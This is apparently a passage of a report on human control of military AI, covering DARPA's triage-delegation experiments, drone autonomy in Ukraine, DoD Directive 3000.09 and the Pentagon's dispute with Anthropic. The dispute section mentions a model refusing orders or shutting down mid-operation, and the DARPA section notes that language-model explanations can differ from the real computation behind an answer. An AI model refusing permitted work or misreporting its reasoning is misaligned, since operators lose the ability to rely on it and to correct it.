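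The third experiment gave a much more favourable result. In the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable. Machines took less than a minute, and the best system reached 97 percent. This compares the best machine with typical human performance, so it overstates the average advantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said his team saw no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* covers problems in the earlier work.

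Even so, the Air Force could have a person review every plan carefully and still plan several times faster than before. People take 19 minutes per plan, and 48 percent of their plans are viable, so each viable plan takes them about 40 minutes of work. If a battle manager spent five minutes checking every plan from the best machine, a viable plan would take about six minutes.

In the second experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One algorithm's recommendations were 70 percent valid before a fix that would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and a person would need five hours to check all 300 at one minute each. In practice, software would have to choose the few options a commander sees, and how well it ranked them would matter more than how many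 there were.

### Does the side that waits for approval lose?

An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security outlet, argues for removing the person because an enemy that lets the machine decide will act many times faster. According to the essay, AI can cut the time needed to observe and understand a situation to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a human decides. Its best evidence comes from cyberattacks, where the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use by attackers fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. The essay also argues that having a human merely sign off takes time and prevents no errors.

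The essay limits its claim to decisions where speed determines the outcome, and concedes that most autonomous military systems lack the test evidence that would justify trusting them. That limit excludes many military decisions. A ten-second approval takes up about a third of the 29 seconds available against a fast missile. But a drone flying 20 kilometres at 90 kilometres an hour takes more than 13 minutes, and a pilot who spends ten seconds choosing the target adds only about 1 percent to that. An hour's review of a strike on a fixed building from a months-old target list does not affect who wins.

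The drone war is therefore poor evidence for the argument from speed. Jamming removes the operator there, and armies can counter jamming in ways that keep the operator. Both sides turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block, although the cable limits their range and can snag. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia has also put cameras and radio relays on long-range drones so that they pass signals to one another. The cameras and relays let a pilot guide a strike on Kyiv from far away. If Beskrestnov's account of 2 December is correct, the drones hit less precisely once they lost that pilot, and Russia was better off with a human in control.

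Removing the operator also did not make the Molniya safe from attack. The drone has no link to jam and gives off no radio signals to detect, but Ukrainian forces had shot one down by July 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage in this field is temporary.

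The competitive argument also depends on what an army counts as a loss. Molfar and AIN warn that large numbers of cheap drones would make up for software that is wrong a quarter of the time. That is true for an attacker who doesn't care what the misdirected quarter hits. Of 100 such drones over a city, 25 would hit something they weren't meant to, and an army that wants to avoid killing civilians or its own troops cannot count those 25 as merely wasted ammunition.

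Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is a better reason to automate. CSIS found broad agreement among Ukrainian officers and manufacturers that machines should replace people in direct combat, because Russia has far more soldiers. Software also shortens training, since the autonomous functions take between 30 minutes and a day to learn. Most of these gains come from automating the flying. A pilot who only had to choose targets, spending ten seconds on each, could in principle handle dozens of drones.

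At the end of 2024, the Ukrainians CSIS interviewed still wanted people to decide whether to attack and operators to be able to override the software. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in the National Guard described existing capabilities as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. But ZIR's makers told CSIS they were working towards a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself within a set zone.

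For an army that wants people to choose targets, the hardest decision is what a drone should do if it loses its link before anyone has picked one. The cautious setting is to turn back, but as the officer near Kyiv showed, an enemy can exploit that just by switching on a jammer. If the drone is set to crash in an empty field instead, the army loses a drone each time. Letting the drone search for a target itself avoids both problems, so an army under heavy jamming will be tempted to allow it even if its commanders would rather have a person choose.

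## DARPA's experiments on when people will let a machine decide

In March 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, announced a programme called In the Moment to study whether people would let a machine make decisions such as those in battlefield triage, where a medic with too many casualties decides whom to treat first. Experienced medics disagree about the right choice even when they know the same facts, so there is no agreed answer to check the machine's decision against. When a drone picks its own target, by contrast, its army can often find out later whether it hit a tank or a decoy.

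DARPA wanted algorithms that could take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", according to the programme text that Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) quote in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*. Matt Turek, the programme's first manager, said in DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) that he also expected the programme to support systems that a person could override. Smith and colleagues illustrate the need for such algorithms with the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, after which a small team at one hospital had to sort more than 200 people with gunshot wounds.

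DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) calls a decision difficult when trusted people disagree, no right answer exists, and people must choose between conflicting values under uncertainty and time pressure. Researchers can't test an algorithm on such decisions by counting its correct answers. Turek's team borrowed an idea from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends. Researchers in that field compare the algorithm's outlines with the range of outlines experts draw, and they call the algorithm comparable to a human if its outlines consistently fall inside that range.

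The In the Moment programme went further and tried to match individual people. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. He contrasts the programme's focus on human traits, such as tolerance for risk, with the usual focus on error rates.

### Matching an algorithm to a medic

Researchers begin by measuring how a medic decides, using short scenarios, called probes, that force a choice between things a medic might care about. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on two attributes: how strongly a person tries to save the most lives, and how much weight the person gives to survivors' later quality of life. The programme's evaluation team measured four others, described in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment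 in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues): merit focus (prioritising patients by their moral responsibility for the situation), affiliation focus (favouring one's own unit), personal safety, and "search or stay" (leaving current patients to look for more).

A partner team then tunes an algorithm to the medic's scores. One type of algorithm retrieves past triage decisions that fit the medic's profile and adapts them to the new case. Another type is a large language model. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) steered this type with written instructions that define an attribute and describe how someone high or low on it behaves.

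*ALIGN* (2025), a paper on software for steering language models in this way, gives an example with two casualties, a thief and a person who tried to stop him. Without special instructions, the model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. When the researchers set it to high "moral desert", an attribute much like merit focus, it treats the other person first and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

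*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes another version, in which the language model only scores how strongly each option expresses the attribute. A simple calculation then picks the option whose score is closest to a target between 0 and 1. For example, the model might give treating the thief first a score of 0.1 for moral desert and treating the bystander first a score of 0.9.

| Medic's own score | Distance to "thief first" | Distance to "bystander first" | Algorithm's choice |
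|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Thief |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Bystander |

This calculation leaves out the injuries. A medic who scores 0.8 might treat the bystander first when both men have broken bones, but the thief first if he is bleeding to death. The algorithm would do the same only if the language model's scores changed with the injuries, or if a second attribute covered medical urgency.

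Hu and colleagues tested how well models followed such settings in 62 written scenarios covering six attributes. Because a language model's answers vary, they asked each question five times with the high setting and five times with the low one. When they wanted a high-setting answer, they subtracted each option's low-setting votes from its high-setting votes. If the model chose the bystander four times with the high setting and once with the low one, he would end up with three votes.

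Without a setting, the best model, a version of Llama 2, matched the intended choice about half the time, no better than a coin flip. With settings and voting, it matched 83 percent of the time for high targets and 86 percent for low ones. Falcon, a smaller model, stayed below 50 percent. These models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards. The scenario writers had also made it obvious which option went with which setting, so the test provides little evidence about cases where people would disagree about what an attribute requires.

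Cohn and colleagues next compute an alignment score, which measures how closely the algorithm's decisions match the medic's. They treat each set of answers as a distribution, because the same medic leans towards saving the most lives more strongly in some cases than in others. They compare the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is usually scaled so that 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they have nothing in common. In a simplified yes-or-no version, suppose a medic chooses to save more lives in 80 percent of cases. An algorithm that does so in 60 percent of cases has a divergence of 0.03 from the medic, and one that does so in 20 percent has a divergence of 0.28.

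The medic and the algorithm could make different choices even with a divergence of 0. If each makes an exception in 20 percent of cases, their distributions are identical, but the exceptions could involve entirely different patients. The medic and the algorithm would then disagree in 40 percent of cases.

Finally, medical professionals review decisions without knowing who made them. DARPA planned to show them decisions from the tuned algorithm, an untuned baseline and a human triage professional, then ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

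### Whom the medics trusted

In their first structured test, Cohn and colleagues found that alignment did not significantly predict participants' trust for either attribute. The 32 participants included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. The team thought it had used too few probes, about 12 per attribute rather than the 30 to 50 it estimated were needed. It also thought the scenarios were too unclear for people to apply their priorities with confidence.

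For the next study, the team added injury-severity scores and cut each scenario to six probes. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for saving the most lives, but not for quality of life. The team then developed a different way of scoring the attributes and reanalysed the same data. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new scoring may well be better, but the team adopted it after a disappointing result, so it needs testing on new participants.

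McVay and colleagues report stronger evidence from 64 of the 75 military participants they recruited from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Most of the recruits were combat medics. Each participant rated decisions from an algorithm that matched them closely, one that matched them poorly and a baseline. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but alignment accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

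When participants had to choose between the matched algorithm and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. Because both options were algorithms, this doesn't show that medics would rather delegate to either one than decide for themselves. DARPA's original plan also included a human professional, but McVay and colleagues report no result for one.

In the second phase, the target was for people to prefer the aligned algorithm to a baseline 85 percent of the time, up from 60 percent, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors. But Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same target as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI. The forced choices don't support this much larger claim.

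Smith and colleagues ran a pilot with 263 civilians who had no triage training. Participants made a choice, then learned what an unseen decision-maker had done in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decision-maker had made the same choice. Explanations had a larger estimated benefit when the participant and the machine had disagreed, but the difference is too uncertain to show whether they helped more after disagreement or agreement. Smith and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations helped most when the two already agreed.

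British medics took part in a similar trial at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, says the medics learned only afterwards that they had been judging an AI. The announcement does not include results.

### From casualties to computer networks

DARPA had planned to devote the second phase to triage after mass-casualty events. According to Kitware, that phase began in April 2025 and also extended the work to cybersecurity, where decisions involve trade-offs between the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. If an intruder is copying files from a field hospital's server, disconnecting the server stops the theft but also cuts surgeons off from their patients' records. Two competent administrators could disagree about which matters more.

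An algorithm tuned to several attributes must also identify which ones matter in a given case. Kitware says it has added software to predict this. DARPA's current programme page, *In the Moment*, sets the goal of a theory that predicts delegation across fields. The page now describes its subject as "super intelligence", though the triage experiments used ordinary language models and a program that looks up past cases. McVay and colleagues, whose results all come from triage, list cyber defence as possible future research.

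Cybersecurity could provide a test that triage lacks. Engineers can run the same simulated attack twice, once with the server disconnected and once with it left connected, and measure how much data the intruder stole and how long the hospital went without records. The results would not determine how much an hour without records matters, but engineers could use them to identify an algorithm that shares the administrator's priorities and is bad at stopping intruders.

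### Opaque officers and opaque machines

A medic's reasoning is also hidden from others, and people often misreport why they made a choice. Armies still leave medics alone with the wounded and officers alone with their orders. On this view, it is a double standard to demand a full understanding of a machine before delegating to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) makes a related point about financial advisers and doctors. People delegate to them without being certain of their values or abilities, because their competence can outweigh a difference in values. Anaesthetists have likewise used drugs for well over a century without fully knowing how they work, because long experience showed what the drugs do.

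Survey results are mixed on how much people care about understanding a machine. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked people about 100 tasks and found that they rarely wanted full automation. Willingness to delegate correlated with trust in the machine's ability and values, but not strongly with the need to understand its reasons. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to imagine equally accurate systems. For military targeting, most preferred one that reasons as a thoughtful person would over one with unfamiliar or hidden reasoning.

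Full understanding is too strict a requirement, as the double-standard argument holds, because no medic could meet it. But commanders have other reasons to trust a medic, and those reasons may not apply to a machine.

A medic can often guess what a colleague would do in a new case by imagining herself in his place, because their minds work alike. Software may have reached the same answers through different reasoning. Keswani and colleagues point out that designers often model people as adding up weighted factors, while many people said in interviews that they used rules with thresholds. Suppose a medic puts blameless patients first but never leaves anyone to bleed to death. If no probe includes a patient who is about to die, an algorithm that considers only blame will match her on every probe. But if an attacker is bleeding to death and a blameless patient has a minor wound, she will treat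 the attacker first and the algorithm will choose the blameless patient.

The participants in these tests did not know they were judging software, so many probably assumed the decision-maker had a mind like their own. Hiding the source keeps prejudice against machines from affecting the ratings, but it also hides a good reason for caution, and the tests don't show whether medics would delegate to something they knew was a machine. Smith and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray (2018), who found that people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine and the military.

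People also earn trust by being observed over a long time, and software may have an advantage here. An instructor may watch a medic treat a few hundred casualties, whereas engineers can run an algorithm through thousands of simulated ones. But to test whether the algorithm matches a medic, they need her answers to the same cases, and she has answered only a few. If the two agree on six out of six probes, their true rate of agreement could still plausibly be as low as 61 percent. Agreement on fifty out of fifty would raise that lower limit to 94 percent. Both figures apply only to cases like those in the probes.

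McVay and colleagues found that medics' scores on the written probes predicted their behaviour in virtual reality, including the order in which they treated patients. This suggests that the attributes are real features of how medics decide, but not that an algorithm tuned on written probes would keep matching medics in a new setting.

A commander has reason to expect a trained medic to know things no probe covers, such as that the quietest casualty may be the one dying. Training also makes some errors easier to anticipate. A tired medic may forget to recheck a tourniquet, so a unit can assign someone to remind her. Turek warned in 2023 that systems relying mainly on training data can be "notoriously brittle", and he expected triage to need a different approach. The programme's language models still depend on enormous amounts of training data. The case-based program is easier to check, because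 an engineer can look up the past decision it copied.

A language model's explanations could help people anticipate its errors if they gave the real reasons for its choices. Hu and colleagues' system counts the votes and then picks at random one of the explanations that came with the winning answer, so a medic reads the reasoning behind only one vote. Keswani and colleagues add that the reasoning a language model writes out often differs from the computation that produced its answer. People's explanations have the same weakness, so this objection counts against machines only to the extent that we have less other evidence about them than about people.

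Fear of punishment is a weaker reason to trust people than it seems. It may discourage carelessness, but it did little to prevent the honest mistakes aboard the Vincennes and in the Patriot battery in Kuwait, and the armed forces held nobody to account for either. A machine has no career to protect, and Smith and colleagues cite a study by Candrian and Scherer (2022) in which people delegated more readily to an AI than to a person because they thought it less likely to pursue its own interests. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* raises a different worry, that bereaved families may want whoever made the decision to feel regret. That is a reason to have a person answer for the decision, regardless of whether a person or a machine would make it better.

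Holding medics and machines to the same standard would require similar evidence about both, including supervised practice and tests on unfamiliar cases. No army would let a new medic work unsupervised just because she had given the expected answers to a dozen written questions.

### Trust and trustworthiness

DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the goal as AI that "we're willing to trust" and would not be foolish to trust, and the experiments measured the willingness. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a system deserves trust, whether people think it does, and whether they act on it. It cites a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. How much medics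 say they trust a system is therefore an uncertain guide to what they would do, and an even weaker guide to what they should do.

Tuning can even increase trust by copying a fault. Suppose a medic favours his own unit, and an algorithm tuned to him puts a lightly wounded comrade ahead of a badly wounded prisoner. He may trust the algorithm more because it matches his preference. But the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment, so this order would be illegal. Cohn and colleagues recognise a similar danger in tuning an algorithm to a medic who gives great weight to quality of life, because it could give severely disabled patients lower priority. They want medical doctrine to set limits on any tuning.

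Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment*, propose a way to do this. Their method checks an algorithm's choices against the military's guidelines for treating casualties in combat, and allows exceptions similar to those justified in past cases. This would catch the algorithm that puts a comrade with only a scratch first. It would help less with decisions the guidelines don't cover, which are the ones the programme set out to study.

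An algorithm that shares a medic's values exactly could still misread a patient's falling blood pressure. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether to delegate should depend on the agent's accuracy and available actions as well as its values. Trusting an agent with every problem would require almost perfectly matched values and complete confidence in its judgement, which people rarely have. Delegating only particular kinds of cases makes more sense, but someone then has to be able to tell which kind a case is.

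*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows why that is hard. It models a person who hands over a choice without reviewing the result. Cases that differ can look the same to her, so she may delegate too many or too few. Suppose a senior medic hears over the radio only that blast casualties have arrived at an aid post, and must decide whether to leave them to an algorithm. When there is a medically right answer, the algorithm finds it for 90 percent of adults but only 40 percent of children, who make up a fifth of the casualties. The medic would find it for 75 percent of either group. Because the algorithm averages 80 percent, she delegates every case, including the children she would have treated better herself. If the radio report gave the casualties' ages, she could keep the children's cases, and she and the algorithm together would be right 87 percent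 of the time.

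## The US rule on human judgement and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has set the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. American officials often promise a human in the loop, but the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Trump administration cut the company off. The dispute that followed was largely about whether a supplier, the Pentagon or Congress should decide where a machine may act alone.

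### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or mention a human in the loop. The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A commander who sends a weapon into a particular area for an hour, knowing what it attacks and how it performed in tests, may have exercised enough judgement even if nobody sees the target before the weapon fires.

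The rule also has more specific requirements. Operators need controls they can understand and a clear way to switch functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get input from an operator. A drone that lost its link to jamming could therefore keep searching within those limits, but it would have to stop once it reached them because it could not contact an operator.

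This flexibility lets the Navy use the automatic mode of its Phalanx guns, which have seconds to stop a missile, without a person approving every shot. But the same wording leaves the Pentagon to judge what is appropriate for a weapon that targets people, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving this unclear.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree to the development. The second approval requires the under secretary for acquisition instead of the one for research. At each stage, the officials check the legal review, the test results, the operators' training and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. A substantial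 change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

Whether a weapon needs this review depends mainly on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The table applies these definitions to the kinds of systems already described.

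| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator marked | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Gun that fires at missiles approaching its own ship while the crew supervises | Autonomous weapon with an exemption for local defence | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area for soldiers | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
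| Separate program that recommends buildings or people to strike | Probably not a weapon system | No |

The exemption for local defence covers only attacks on objects, so a gun that selected people as targets by itself would need the review. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some jammers, are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver, and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

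The directive doesn't forbid either of the searching drones. The officials could approve both if they were satisfied with the tests, the legal review and the limits on use.

### Software that only recommends targets

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that point out possible targets to operators or rank the targets operators have selected. The directive would therefore cover a ranking program built into a missile launcher, but probably not the same program run by analysts on a separate computer.

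*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) treats the use of AI in developing targets as a gap in regulation. A lawyer could argue that a platform such as Maven is part of the weapon systems it supports, since the military's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system. But DiNapoli is a US Army lawyer who supports military use of AI under human control, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

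Even if the directive did cover Maven, the platform would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. The rules on testing and training would still apply, and they might have helped before the strike on the Minab school. Officials including the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force must set up training so that operators and commanders understand a system's limits. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records, which it did not do. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI do apply to recommendation software, and they call for well-defined uses and testing within those uses, but they do not require approval from three senior officials.

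### The versions of 2012, 2023 and 2026

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained the phrase about appropriate levels of judgement. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, growing from 15 pages to 24, but imposed no major new limits. It also widened the defensive exemptions to cover weapons protecting unmanned vehicles and vessels.

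On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. That month Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December.

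An annual review is reasonable for technology that changes this fast. It also means the main American limit on autonomous weapons can change every year without a vote in Congress, though the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days.

### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 and reportedly used it through Maven in the war with Iran. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to accept, and Anthropic refused on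 the 26th.

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had banned. WFMD reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". A weapon that a commander switches on and sends into an area does involve a human, so his statement may rule out less than it seems to.

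The sanctions began on 27 February, when Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth used two different laws to formally declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. His department then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented and reports Anthropic's claim that it cost the company billions of dollars in lost business.

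Other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's wording. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to any lawful use before Anthropic's deadline, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. The terms OpenAI published allow all lawful purposes, but they bar the military from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so the clause could still allow the models to direct an autonomous weapon that has passed the senior review. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, which would make them hard to use in a drone that has lost its connection.

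### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026), but it prevents the government from turning a disagreement over contract terms into a wider campaign against the company.

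The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

| Measure | Effect | Latest known ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Stopped the whole government from using Claude | Judge Lin blocked it |
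| Hegseth's order to contractors | Barred them from any business with Anthropic | Judge Lin blocked it |
| First supply-chain designation | Labelled Anthropic a security risk | Judge Lin struck it down |
| Second designation, under a 2018 procurement law | Excludes Claude from Pentagon systems, including contractors' work on them | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Both sides based their case on AI's unreliability. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They thought this might justify treating Claude as a risk. But every large language model is unpredictable to some degree, including those the Pentagon kept, and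 Claude differed from those only in Anthropic's restrictions and the government's distrust of the company.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was apparently still pending in early December, leaving Claude shut out of Pentagon systems. Neither court had to decide whether a language model is fit to control a weapon.

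### Who should set the limit

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its product. A manufacturer can reasonably refuse to supply a part for a use in which it may fail and kill people, and the customer can buy from someone else. Anthropic has seen Claude make mistakes in far more settings than any general has. This argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, though it should weaken if tests show that the technology has become reliable. It offers little support for the ban on surveillance, because Anthropic defends that ban as a matter of fundamental rights, in which an AI company has no special expertise.

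The government's best argument is that a commander who plans an operation around software has to be able to rely on it, knowing that it will work and that nobody outside the chain of command can withdraw it halfway through. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, says that the San Francisco ruling gave too little weight to uncertainty about this. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Unlike Anthropic's leaders, the president can be voted out of office.

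Disputes over wording make this worry more serious. The directive classes a ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself as an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether a model that helped such a gun tell missiles from aircraft would be taking part in "lethal autonomous warfare", since the missile has nobody on board. If the contract didn't settle the point, an officer might have to ask the company's lawyers.

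But the fear of a sudden shutdown does not by itself justify demanding that suppliers allow all lawful uses. A contract that bans some uses cannot stop software in the middle of a battle. To do that, the supplier would need a remote switch or a model trained to refuse. The Pentagon can address the switch directly, and according to Small Wars Journal (2026), Trump's June memorandum requires contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. A model that might refuse an order is harder to deal with, and the Pentagon would have to find those refusals in testing or choose a different model.

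Limiting the military to "lawful" uses also restrains it less than it seems to. The law of war applies to every weapon, but no American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon writes Directive 3000.09 itself. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use is largely agreeing to whatever the next version of the directive allows.

This makes Congress the best place for a lasting limit. A statute would bind every supplier and every defense secretary, and legislators would have to debate it in public. A company's terms cover only its own product and can change with its management or finances. Until a statute exists, a refusal like Anthropic's is one of the few outside checks on the Pentagon's judgement, which is a reason not to let the government punish the company for refusing.

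### What Congress is considering

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a set of rules on 10 June as part of its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the rules as largely supportive of autonomous weapons. The draft would write the senior review into law and repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also add detail that the directive lacks. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and log failures and near misses in a central repository.

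The records could matter most. If the duty to keep them covered recommendation software as well as weapons, an inquiry like the one into the Minab strike could look up what a program had displayed and when. The repository could show how often systems such as Patriot and Aegis nearly fire at the wrong aircraft.

The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions. According to Liang, the administration's budget request would cut that office's budget by two thirds. The office would then struggle to test more systems more thoroughly, even if the statute required it.

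The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is shorter. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy, taking many of the same issues into account, but leaves most of the decisions to the department. Several Democrats introduced separate bills, and parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam went into the Senate text. Another section, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study whether AI is eroding essential combat skills, the danger Bainbridge described in 1983. Liang wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass the full Congress.

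### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While Congress debated limits, Hegseth set out to field more drones more quickly. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a 30 November memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

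The memo gives the command the mission of rapidly building and sustaining cheap unmanned forces on a large scale and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with inexpensive drones. The mission statement does not mention human judgement. The directive would still apply, so the omission isn't sinister, but the statement shows what the commander's superiors are likely to measure.

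Congress must authorise any new combatant command. The Senate committee's draft already proposes a command for robotics and autonomous systems. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy to buy equipment and train people. Under the directive, the services test their own autonomous weapons and certify that operators can exercise appropriate judgement. The new command might take over some of these duties while under orders to field drones quickly. The senior review and the testing office would then become more important as outside checks. Tucker (2026), in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, points out that the command has earlier experience to draw on. The Patriot inquiries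 are one record it could use.

### Dropping the loop

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using the loop as a test. He objects first that people can define the loop however they like. A driver who sets a car's adaptive cruise control and then steers is in the loop for the journey but only on the loop for the car's speed. The Air Force is developing unmanned aircraft to fly alongside a piloted fighter, whose pilot would "call plays" as in American football. Whether that pilot is in the loop depends on whether the loop covers the whole mission or a single shot.

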